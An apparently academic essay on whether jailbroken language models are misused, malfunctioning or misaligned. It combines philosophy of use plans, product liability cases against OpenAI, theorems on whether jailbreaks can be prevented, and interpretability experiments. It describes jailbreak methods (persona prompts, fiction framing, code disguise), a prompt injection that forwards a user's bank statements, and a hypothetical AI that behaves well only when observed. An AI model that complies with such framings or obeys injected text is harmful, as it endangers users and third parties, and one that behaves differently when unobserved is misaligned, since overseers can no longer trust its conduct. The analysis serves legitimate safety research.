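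A jailbreak is normally improper use. The standard use plan for a chatbot is to type a question and read the answer, but developers attach conditions to it. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass its protective measures. Someone who rewords a request to get past a refusal usually knows they have left the accepted plan. They may be following a different plan, since Houkes and Vermaas allow that users can devise their own. A jailbreaking prompt that hobbyists share online, with advice on when to use it, is a use plan that the designers never wanted.

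The poisoner uses the model improperly and for a bad purpose. A hobbyist who tricks a chatbot into swearing also uses it improperly, but does little harm. A tester the developer hired to look for weaknesses may type exactly what the poisoner types, but with the developer's permission and for a good purpose.

The tester is a problem for the strong misuse verdict. Suppose the tester and the poisoner send the same model the same story about a chemistry lesson, and it gives both of them the recipe. If the poisoner's bad intentions meant that the model hadn't failed, it would have failed only with the tester, even though it did the same thing in response to the same words. More plausibly, the model failed both times or neither time, and the motives matter only to our judgement of the people.

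Floridi and colleagues trace malfunction to gaps between the function a designer intends and the purpose a user has in mind. Every malicious jailbreak involves such a gap, because the user wants what the developer tried to prevent. But a burglar who uses a navigation app also has a purpose its designers didn't intend, and the app still works perfectly. So neither the conflict of purposes nor the user's wrongdoing settles whether a jailbroken model malfunctioned.

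Tampering with a model's weights is closer to redesigning the model than to any kind of use, and the adversary may publish the altered model with a new use plan. Developers who publish their weights often expect people to modify them, so even retraining may be proper use until it removes the model's refusals.

### The kitchen knife

A murderer who stabs someone with a kitchen knife uses it the same way a cook does. The knife has no disposition to refuse, so the murderer didn't have to defeat anything in it, and the only failure is the murderer's.

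A closer comparison for a jailbroken model is a car with an alcohol interlock, a device that keeps the engine from starting until the driver gives a sober breath sample. Suppose a drunk man gets a sober friend to blow into the device and then drives into a cyclist. Both men are to blame, and the engine and steering worked as they should. We can still ask whether the interlock was any good. This is an obvious way to cheat, and some manufacturers fit a camera to catch it. An interlock that a friend's breath can defeat might be acceptable, but one that accepted air from a bicycle pump would be bad however guilty the driver was.

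A model's trained refusal is like a safety interlock on a machine. The user is no less guilty for having had to get round it, and arguably more so, because that took deliberate effort. But we can assess the refusal as well as the user's conduct.

This seems unfair to companies that train their models to refuse, because only they can be accused of having refusals that malfunction. But a product can have something wrong with it without malfunctioning, and a company that sells a capable model with no refusals can be criticized for leaving them out. Similarly, if a carmaker sold cars without interlocks specifically to convicted drunk drivers, nobody could say that an interlock had failed, but we would want to know why the cars didn't have them.

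Whether the second criticism is fair depends on what the maker could have done. It would be very hard to make a knife that cuts meat but not people without spoiling it for cooks, because a knife gets no information about what its owner is planning. A model gets the user's request, which often reveals a good deal. A blunt request for poison gas is easy to recognise, but the fraudster's request for an invoice isn't, and in that case the model has about as little information about the user's plans as the knife does.

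### Why a faithful servant is easier to misuse

A model that readily does what people ask is useful to people with both good and bad intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine whether making AI systems more aligned also makes them easier to misuse. They focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking, but they suggest that the same tradeoff may exist in a milder form today.

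The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that a completely aligned AGI tries, by definition, to do whatever its operators want, so operators who want to dominate everyone else can use it for that. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whom the system is aligned with (the "alignment target"). A system aligned with a small group gives no weight to anyone outside it, but the argument fails if the target includes everyone whose interests matter morally. The definition of alignment therefore doesn't guarantee a tradeoff between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, and we have to look at the methods developers use.

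Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a system has to be predictable and useful before anyone can carry out an elaborate plan with it, and that alignment training makes it so. A model that has only learned to predict text might respond to a request for a weapon recipe with more questions of the same kind, or with a short story. Training it to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to answer the question, and to answer it correctly. Developers also train it to be harmless, which makes it less likely to answer, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without much training in helpfulness or honesty would be far less dangerous to begin with.

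The same methods can also make a safe model dangerous. The Anthropic researchers who developed constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human grading with a model's feedback, acknowledged that it makes harmful systems easier to train. How far an adversary can go depends on access. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to jailbreak it, but retraining it requires the weights or a developer's service that lets customers train it. Editing the model's internal activity usually requires the weights. The developer has all of this access, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard misuse by the people who build a system as the most straightforward case.

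They make an exception for research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile. This research could prevent jailbreaks without making the system more obedient, so they don't think it would lead to misuse as directly. But a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its developer had given it bad goals.

The argument is plausible but, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit, speculative. It covers only a few alignment techniques, and one of them, training for harmlessness, exists largely to prevent misuse. It shows that a model can be easy to misuse because its developer succeeded in aligning it, but not that alignment does more harm than good.

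This fits a jailbroken model well. A model that gives the poisoner the recipe acts against the developer's wishes, but it does so with the helpfulness that the developer gave it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about systems that are controllable enough to carry out instructions but not robust enough to resist the wrong ones.

They see no conflict between the labels "misused" and "misaligned". They discuss jailbreaks as a way for users to misuse a model, and also say that a model without such weaknesses would be aligned, at least in that respect. On their account, the poisoner can misuse the model because it is only partly aligned.

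Training models to follow users more faithfully would therefore do nothing to stop jailbreaks and might make them worse. Training them to always obey the developer would protect against poisoners, but would leave everyone else relying on the developer's good intentions.

### When the user is the victim

The user is the victim in a prompt injection. For example, a user asks an assistant to sort their mail, and hidden text in an email gets it to forward their bank statements to a stranger. In Houkes and Vermaas's terms, the user followed the designers' plan and used it for its intended goal, so user misuse can't explain the result.

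The stranger is certainly to blame, and a defender of the misuse verdict could say that the stranger misused the assistant, but this doesn't clear the assistant. The strong misuse verdict assumes that a tool serves whoever is using it, so that serving a bad user is no fault in the tool. But the stranger wasn't using the assistant, and serving its user would have meant ignoring the hidden text. The comparison with a knife fails altogether here, because a written message can't make a knife stop serving the person holding it.

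A prompt injection is also easier to call a malfunction than a jailbreak is. A poisoner arguably fails Baker's condition about competent, intended use, but someone sorting mail meets it, because an assistant that handles mail has to cope with messages from strangers. The user may have been careless to let the assistant send documents without asking first, but choosing a setting the product offers isn't misuse.

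Whether the assistant is also misaligned depends on why it obeyed. It may have been trying to serve its user and mistaken the hidden text for the user's wishes, like a secretary who acts on a forged note from the boss. In Christiano's sense of alignment, it would then be aligned but mistaken. An assistant that obeys any instruction, whoever wrote it, has a different problem, because it isn't really working for its user. Either assistant would have forwarded the bank statements, so the forwarding alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

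Jailbreaks and prompt injections can exploit the same weakness. Suppose a model will drop its safety rules if a piece of text falsely claims to come from the developer. If the user types that text to get instructions for making a weapon, it is a jailbreak and the user is at fault. If a stranger hides it in a web page to turn the model against the user, it is a prompt injection and the stranger is at fault. In both cases the model acts on a claim of authority that it had no reason to accept, so identifying who did wrong doesn't explain what went wrong in the model.

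### Foreseeable misuse in law

The law rarely lets a product's maker assume that everyone will use it properly. The European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of this misuse as well as those of intended use, and take measures against both.

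A general chatbot isn't high-risk by default, but providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them with adversarial inputs and reduce the most serious risks. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their output. That requirement seems to cover a job applicant who hides instructions to the model in a CV.

The AI Act sets out the precautions companies must take, while product liability law determines who pays when someone gets hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. If the injured person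 was partly at fault, however, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it.

American courts reached a similar position in car crash cases. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a car's steering column had injured its driver in a head-on collision. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design for collisions because they aren't part of a car's intended use. A federal appeals court disagreed, because a carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash. A driver who is to blame for a crash can still have a complaint about the steering column's design.

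In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It is also defective if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. Misuse frees the maker from all liability only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury can still divide the responsibility and reduce the damages by the injured person's share.

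By that standard, the poisoner's lie about being a chemistry teacher is foreseeable, because developers know about such stories and train their models against them. A string of apparent nonsense that took specialists weeks to find is harder to foresee in detail, although developers should expect someone to look for one. Foreseeability alone doesn't make the design defective, because the court may find that no feasible design would have resisted the attack.

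Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product, which matters because a service provider is normally liable only for negligence. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, courts in two recent cases asked whether the feature at issue works like something the law already regulates, such as a safety mechanism, and avoided the general question about software. In 2025 a federal court in Florida took this approach in a suit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The ruling, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

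A jailbroken answer is hard to place on either side of that line, because the recipe is an expression but the complaint would be about the safeguard that should have kept it from the user.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI has cited misuse in its defence against a lawsuit over a user's death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, with claims including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them (Fortune, 2025).

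The case involves something close to a jailbreak. According to The New York Times, ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged Adam to seek help, but he learned to get past its safeguards by saying his questions were research for a story. The newspaper reported that he got this idea from ChatGPT, which had told him it could discuss the subject for fiction.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT, and described his use as unauthorised, unintended and unforeseeable. It pointed to terms that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

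The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He complained that OpenAI blamed Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

In the language of use plans, Edelson is saying that this was proper use. If ChatGPT did suggest the story, that is a strong reply, because Adam got the plan from the product itself. A user who follows a product's own suggestion may break the written terms, but the maker can't easily call the result unforeseeable. OpenAI's figure of 100 warnings also helps both sides, because it shows that the safeguards often worked but suggests that the system had plenty of evidence of danger during the conversations.

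OpenAI might still win. The Raines have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT contributed to their son's death, and OpenAI disputes the cause. A jury could accept that Adam broke the terms of use but still hold the company partly responsible. The jury could reach any of these outcomes without deciding whether the model had the wrong goals.

The courts have not yet resolved these questions. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' suit with other suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* (early 2026) notes that the Raine court had not ruled on duty, defect or causation.

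The group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that its design is defective.

Adam Raine was the person harmed, and he was a child, so his case is very different from the poisoner's. A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to the poisoner's case, because the user was the gunman. The woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

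That argument doesn't depend only on the gunman's guilt, which nobody doubts. It also depends on what OpenAI could have known and what it owed to strangers. Much may depend on how specifically a company has to foresee a crime. OpenAI could hardly have predicted this particular attack, but any developer that trains a model to refuse to help with violence has foreseen that some users will want such help.

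In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company advertised its products as safe when they weren't, so the suits mostly avoid the question of who misused them. Some of the complaints mention that users can easily get around certain guardrails. If OpenAI told parents that the guardrails would protect their children, a user who got past them may have broken OpenAI's rules, but that wouldn't make that promise true.

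## What mathematical results show about whether jailbreaks can be prevented

If no useful model could resist every jailbreak, being jailbreakable would be weak evidence that a particular model is misaligned or malfunctioning. An unavoidable weakness isn't a misfunction by Floridi and colleagues' definition, and it wouldn't reveal bad aims either, because models with good aims would have it too. Several researchers have tried to prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable, but their proofs concern simplified descriptions of language models, and the results depend heavily on what those descriptions assume.

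### The model as a mixture

The best-known proof is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. The model's probability of producing a given text is a weighted average of the two components' probabilities of producing it. Before anyone types a prompt, the ill-behaved component has a small weight, α, which refusal training reduces.

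A prompt shifts these weights. If the ill-behaved component is three times as likely as the well-behaved one to produce a given sentence, adding that sentence to the prompt triples the odds that the ill-behaved component produces the text that comes next. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can work. Suppose the ill-behaved component's odds start at one to a million and each adversarial sentence triples them. After eight sentences, its probability is still under 1%. After thirteen, the odds have grown by a factor of 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, which makes the probability about 61%. After sixteen, it is about 98%. If better training had made the component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only six or seven extra sentences to reach the same probability.

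The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the ill-behaved component must have a weight above zero. Second, it must stay distinguishable from the well-behaved one. In text that the ill-behaved component writes, each new sentence must on average be more probable under that component than under the well-behaved one, by more than a fixed amount, β, on a logarithmic scale. (In the example, β is log 3, or about 1.1.) Third, the ill-behaved component's average score must stay at or below some negative number, γ, whatever the prompt, when sentences are scored from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good.

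Given these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any positive margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β sentences, which is sixteen sentences with the numbers above and an ε of 0.1.

They also prove that some common precautions only make the attacker write more. If the operator puts instructions to behave well before the user's prompt, the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to their length. If the system writes n answers and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs another (log n)/β sentences, or about four for a hundred answers in the example. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's own refusals, which favour the well-behaved component.

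### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

The theorem guarantees only that a prompt can make the model behave about as badly as its ill-behaved component. It doesn't guarantee that the right prompt can make a model do anything with near certainty, though people often read it that way. Suppose the ill-behaved component writes out a poison-gas recipe 30% of the time when asked, and the well-behaved one never does. Thirteen sentences then raise the model's chance of giving the recipe to about 18%, and no number of sentences will raise it above 30%.

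*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) expresses this limit as a formula. The chance of a harmful answer is pₛ + (pₕ − pₛ) × P, where pₛ and pₕ are the chances of a harmful answer in the model's safe and harmful modes, and P is the probability that the model is in the harmful mode. The prompt can push P towards 1, but the chance of a harmful answer never exceeds pₕ. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues is also limited to the model's next sentence, so it doesn't cover a longer answer such as a complete recipe.

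The mixture assumes very little, since any probability distribution can be split into two parts. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the two parts stay distinguishable, so that every further sentence keeps raising the odds. Suppose instead that each sentence had half the effect of the one before, on a logarithmic scale. The first would triple the odds, the next would multiply them by about 1.7, the next by about 1.3, and so on. However long the prompt, the odds would never rise more than ninefold, from one in a million to nine in a million. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result survives if the effect fades slowly enough, but whether it fades that slowly in a real model has to be measured.

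Wolf and colleagues took measurements on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Since nobody can extract a model's ill-behaved component, they trained a copy to behave disagreeably and used that as a stand-in. A few sentences written by the copy were enough to make the original behave similarly. This supports the general picture, but the experiment tested disagreeable remarks rather than anything as harmful as weapon recipes, and a specially trained copy may be easier to tell apart from the original than any component inside it. The estimate of β was about five times smaller for the model before refusal training. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

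Zhang and colleagues tested the mixture idea on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images. They varied the examples in its prompt, recorded its internal activity, and found that two clusters described that activity better than one, three or four. This evidence comes from a single model, and the clusters may partly reflect how the researchers chose the examples. Their equations also include a correction for repetition, because several examples of the same kind of harm have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition is therefore one way an attacker's sentences could become less effective.

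### Two more arguments that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, start from the number of possible answers. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. The adversary can change only the query, and can shift the probabilities of the model's answers by at most a distance ε. The model counts as jailbroken if the total probability of its harmful answers reaches a small threshold.

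They prove that the adversary can find a jailbreak with probability at least 1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ). Φ lies between 0 and 1 and rises towards 1 as the adversary becomes stronger and as harmful answers outnumber safe ones. γₛ measures how heavily training concentrates models in the region that the adversary can't reach. The probability is over the models that training could produce, so it is not an attack success rate.

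The guarantee depends heavily on γₛ. For example, with invented values of 0.999 for Φ and 10 for γₛ, the adversary succeeds with probability at least 99%. If γₛ is 1,000 instead, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. The proof therefore doesn't rule out training that makes a model extremely safe. A bomb recipe can be phrased in countless ways, but all of them together can still have a tiny probability. The proof also assumes that the model can still produce harmful answers after training, and that the adversary can find the queries that shift the probabilities.

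Su and colleagues trace part of the problem to a fixable feature of common training methods, which penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier version, even on harmful requests. For those requests, they instead compared the model with the earlier model's answers to a safer version of the prompt. This modestly reduced the average attack success rate, from 42% to 37% on one standard test and from 28% to 21% on another, with a slight loss of helpfulness.

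Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that complete resistance to jailbreaks can conflict with usefulness. They consider small changes to the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. These changes move the model from refusing towards answering while it still classifies the request as harmful. To rule out every such change, the network's main parts would have to perform one particular calculation exactly on harmful requests. The same parts also handle harmless requests, and the functions they compute are so smooth that their behaviour in one region determines their behaviour everywhere nearby. If harmless requests need a different calculation, no setting of the model's weights can perform both.

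This proof covers only perfect removal. A developer might get close enough that no attacker could exploit what was left. Attackers also have to type words, which gives them less freedom than someone who can adjust the numbers directly.

### A jailbreak can exist without anyone finding it

A LessWrong commenter answered Wolf and colleagues by pointing to passwords, and encryption supports the same point. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break any method that protects long messages with a short key, yet people rely on such methods every day.

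*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that a machine-learning system can be secure against attackers with realistic computing power even if altered inputs that fool it exist. In the paper's example, each input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. Finding an altered input that fools the classifier means forging a signature, which these attackers can't do unless standard cryptography fails. The example was constructed for the proof, and the paper leaves open whether anything similar is possible for practical tasks such as recognising images.

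*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that finding a reasonably short prompt that makes a language model give a chosen output to a set standard is NP-hard. Roughly, this means no known method solves every case quickly. Particular cases can still be easy, though, and hobbyists have jailbroken many models by hand.

The comparison with passwords also has a weakness, because a wrong guess at a password reveals nothing about how close it was, whereas in the mixture each sentence raises the odds of bad behavior a little, so an attacker can make progress step by step. Wolf and colleagues prove, with one further assumption, that most sufficiently long texts from the ill-behaved component would work as jailbreaks. But they got their texts from a retrained copy of the model, and outsiders can't make such a copy if the developer keeps the weights private.

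*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) points out that a failed search for a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Testers can still estimate how much effort it takes to find one, as FAR.AI did. That effort matters more for judging a particular model than whether a jailbreak exists. The theorems may excuse a developer whose model has some jailbreak, but none of them implies that a useful model has to give a poison-gas recipe to anyone who claims to teach chemistry.

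### Filters around the model

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues applies to what a model writes, but a company can stop some of that text from reaching the user. A system that replaces every answer with a refusal can't be jailbroken, but it is harder to guarantee safety while keeping the system useful.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, manage this for chatbots with a narrow subject, such as health advice. They add a small guide model trained only on text about that subject. The main model proposes an answer, and the system passes it on only if the main model's probability for it isn't too far above the guide's. The guide doesn't receive the user's prompt, so no prompt can affect its probabilities.

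Whatever the prompt, the system's probability of giving a particular answer is provably at most 2^(kN) × T × G. G is the guide's probability for the answer, N is the answer's length, k sets how strict the comparison is, and T is the number of tries. A guide trained on health advice gives a tiny probability to a plan for tax fraud, so a jailbreak meant to get one will almost never work.

However, the guarantee covers only one exact wording at a time, and a forbidden answer can be worded in many ways. The method also needs the system's subject to be clearly different from what the system should withhold. It would be much less useful for a chemistry tutor, because a poison-gas recipe looks a lot like ordinary chemistry.

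*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a guarantee for another defence, SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in the prompt. The guarantee assumes that altering enough characters in an attacking string will very probably stop it from working. That is reasonable for strings that look like nonsense, but an attack written in ordinary language, such as a story about a chemistry lesson, can still work with a few typing errors.

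In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptographic assumptions to construct models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish prompts that lead to harmful answers from innocent ones. They prove a related result for filters that check the answers. These theorems show that such filters can't protect every possible model, which is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that safety can't come from external filters alone. Ball, Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that the models they constructed may behave in contrived ways, so an ordinary chatbot may be easier to protect.

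### Rewards that favour the wrong answer

These results are about preventing jailbreaks and don't explain what goes wrong when one succeeds. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) attribute jailbreaks to rewards that rank a harmful answer above a better one. Developers rarely publish their rewards, so Xie and colleagues infer them from how training changed the model. An answer's "implicit reward" is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. The reward is misspecified for a prompt if the harmful answer has a higher implicit reward than the harmless one.

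For example, when someone bluntly asks for a poison gas recipe, training might make a refusal nine times more likely and the recipe a hundred times less likely, so the implicit reward favours refusing. If the request comes with the teacher's story, the same training might halve the chance of a refusal and double the chance of the recipe. The implicit reward then favours giving the recipe, so it is misspecified for that prompt.

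Xie and colleagues tried this measure on five models, each with its own hidden trigger phrase that makes it give harmful answers. The reward was misspecified for about 20% of prompts without a trigger, about 40% with another model's trigger, and nearly 99% with the model's own. The last figure isn't surprising, since the harmful answers in the test came from the same model when prompted with its trigger.

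A jailbreak can also succeed when the implicit reward favours refusing. If training raised the chance of a refusal from 1% to 10% and hardly changed the chance of the recipe, it made refusal more likely, but not likely enough. When the reward is misspecified, the measure doesn't show why. Xie and colleagues mention mistakes by the people who compared answers and a failure to generalise to unfamiliar prompts. In the first case the developer rewarded the wrong thing, while the second is closer to goal misgeneralisation.

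### Deception or confusion

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, proposes using mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another, to distinguish two kinds of misalignment. A system is confused if its actual goal has little mutual information with the goal people intended. It is deceptive if you can learn much less about its behaviour from its goal when someone is observing it than when nobody is.

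Young illustrates this with two AI gardeners whose owners both want natural-looking gardens of native plants. One has come to equate beauty with symmetry, and proudly shows its owner imported tulips planted in hexagons. The other understands what its owner wants but aims to save itself work, so it grows plain grass and plants native flowers only for the owner's visits.

A jailbreak could work on either a confused model or a deceptive one. If the model is confused, training gave it a weak or incomplete safety goal that another goal, such as following instructions, easily overrides. If it is deceptive, it behaves safely while it seems to be under observation, and the jailbreak works by suggesting that nobody is checking or that the rules no longer apply. The chemistry teacher's story fits confusion better because it doesn't suggest that the model is unobserved. A persona without rules could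 fit either explanation.

A transcript can't show whether a model was confused or deceptive, since either kind may write the same recipe. Young suggests varying whether the system appears to be under observation. If the same cover story worked far more often when the prompt implied that nobody was watching, that would be evidence of deception. The definitions are hard to apply because nobody can yet read a language model's goals precisely enough to calculate the mutual information. Young proposes starting with simple simulated agents.

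Mutual information measures whether two things are related, not whether they agree. A system that always wanted the opposite of what people intended would have high mutual information with their intentions, so by this measure it wouldn't be confused. The definitions also leave out the gullible assistant, which has the right goal but is mistaken about the user because it believes the teacher's story. Even an experiment that ruled out deception would still have to distinguish a bad goal from a false belief.

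## What experiments on jailbroken models show

A bad goal and a false belief can lead a model to give the same poison-gas recipe, but its internal activity should differ between the two cases. If the model mistakes the supposed chemistry teacher's request for a harmless one, its activity should resemble what harmless requests produce. If it detects the danger and helps anyway, its activity should contain some sign of the danger. Researchers have looked for such signs, mostly in small models whose weights anyone can download. Other experiments test whether a jailbroken model also behaves badly without being asked to, and whether it becomes less capable.

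### Finding a direction for a concept

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. After every layer, the model's state at that token is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers study how a model represents harmfulness by recording these lists for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They average the lists in each set, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and rescale the difference to a length of one. They call the result a direction because it points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one.

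Suppose, unrealistically, that each list had only two numbers, and that the averages were (7, 5) for harmful requests and (4, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To score a request, we multiply its two numbers by these and add the results. The harmful average scores 8.2 and the harmless average scores 3.2. A new request at (6, 4) scores 6.8, which is closer to the harmful average.

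In 2024 Arditi and colleagues used this method to find a direction for refusal. Removing it from a model's activity made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues then found that the result depends on where in the prompt researchers measure the activity. At the last token of the user's request, the direction seems to indicate whether the request is harmful. At the tokens that the chat software adds just after the request, it seems to indicate whether the model is about to refuse. The two can differ, so a model could in principle represent a request as harmful without moving towards a refusal.

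Earlier work by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, had suggested the same. They trained simple classifiers to sort requests using models' internal activity. After the first few layers, the classifiers distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more than 95% of the time, even in models that had received no refusal training. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn the difference from ordinary text and that later training links it to refusal. They argued that jailbreaks disrupt that link without affecting the early recognition. Their evidence was that the classifiers could also sort requests into harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts. But jailbreak prompts may have stood out because they were long and strange, so this doesn't show that the models recognized them as harmful.

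### What happens to the harm signal in a jailbreak

Chua, Wu and colleagues ran a more direct test in *HARC* (July 2026). They computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then measured the scores of successful jailbreaks on each direction. They used DAN prompts for persona framing and an attack that hides the request in computer code for disguised requests. For persuasive reframing, they used an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, often to make it look educational, until the target complies.

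Each attack produced a different pattern in Llama. Persona prompts scored high on harmfulness but low on refusal, as if the model had detected the harm but this had not triggered a refusal. Rewritten requests scored lower on harmfulness than harmless requests did. Requests disguised as code scored low on both, much like harmless requests.

The refusal signal was active for the rewritten requests, but the model complied anyway. This fits badly with the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress the signal while the model is reading the prompt. Either the signal was too weak to cause a refusal, or something else decides the outcome in these cases.

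In Qwen, persona prompts and rewritten requests both scored moderate to high on harmfulness and refusal, with persona prompts closer to ordinary harmful requests. Disguising requests as code made them look harmless in both models, while rewriting them did so only in Llama.

To study what happens once the model starts to answer, Chua and colleagues then computed new directions from the average activity over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. In both models, answers to persona prompts and rewritten requests scored about as high on harmfulness as other harmful answers. Answers to code-disguised requests scored lower, but still above harmless answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model "knows what it is producing" but doesn't turn this into a refusal. By then it has already begun to comply, and ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few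 words of an answer.

The harm signal seems to only partly undermine the defence that a jailbroken model is merely gullible. If a real chemistry teacher asked for the recipe and the model wrote it out, the signal would presumably be just as strong, because the answer would still contain instructions for making a poison gas. The signal shows that the model detects dangerous content, but the model may still believe the story about why someone needs it. The signal is evidence against a different excuse, that the model cannot recognise that the text is dangerous.

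### Tying recognition to refusal

If some jailbreaks work by separating a model's recognition of harm from its refusal, then joining the two should make those jailbreaks fail. Chua and colleagues tested this with a training method called HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling). It rewards a model for activating both signals together on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones, both while it reads the prompt and while it answers. HARC also includes examples of refusals, so they compared it with ordinary refusal training on the same examples. The table gives the attack success rates.

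| Attack | Llama, original | Llama, refusal training only | Llama, HARC | Qwen, original | Qwen, refusal training only | Qwen, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 47% | 5% | 6% | 75% | 16% | 14% |
| Persuasive appeals | 66% | 4% | 1% | 73% | 28% | 4% |
| Nested fiction | 25% | 9% | 1% | 64% | 9% | 1% |
| Code disguise | 35% | 46% | 29% | 42% | 51% | 34% |
| Average | 43% | 16% | 9% | 63% | 26% | 13% |

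HARC cut the average success rate of jailbreaks more than fourfold in both models, but ordinary refusal training accounts for much of that drop. The coupling has a clearer effect on responses to harmless requests. On one standard test, ordinary refusal training raised Llama's rate of needless refusals from 11% to 24%, whereas HARC lowered it to under 4%. This is the expected result if a model refuses because it detects harm rather than because a request resembles its training examples.

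The code disguise was the exception. Chua and colleagues plausibly explain that their method strengthens a harm signal that is already there, and a request disguised as code produces almost none. This is further evidence that the disguise works by keeping the model from recognizing harm. They didn't include the DAN persona attack in this comparison, although DAN prompts activated both signals after the training.

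HARC does little against weight tampering. Someone with access to the weights could undo it with about 160 harmful examples.

### Does a readable signal amount to knowledge?

A model could contain a harm signal that it never uses, just as a smoke alarm could record the smoke level in a log that its siren never uses. Anyone who read the log could tell that the room was on fire, but we wouldn't say that the alarm knew and chose to stay silent. Adding or removing the refusal direction changes what a model does, which is evidence that the model uses it. The evidence that models use the harmfulness direction is weaker, although HARC's success suggests that training can make them use it.

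It is also uncertain whether the direction measures harm, just as it is uncertain what refusal was selected for. Chua and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a standard collection of blunt demands and their harmless ones from everyday chat. The two sets differ in tone and vocabulary as well as in danger, so the direction may partly measure how alarming a request sounds. Rewriting a request makes it sound less alarming, which would then lower its score even if the model represented the danger in some other way.

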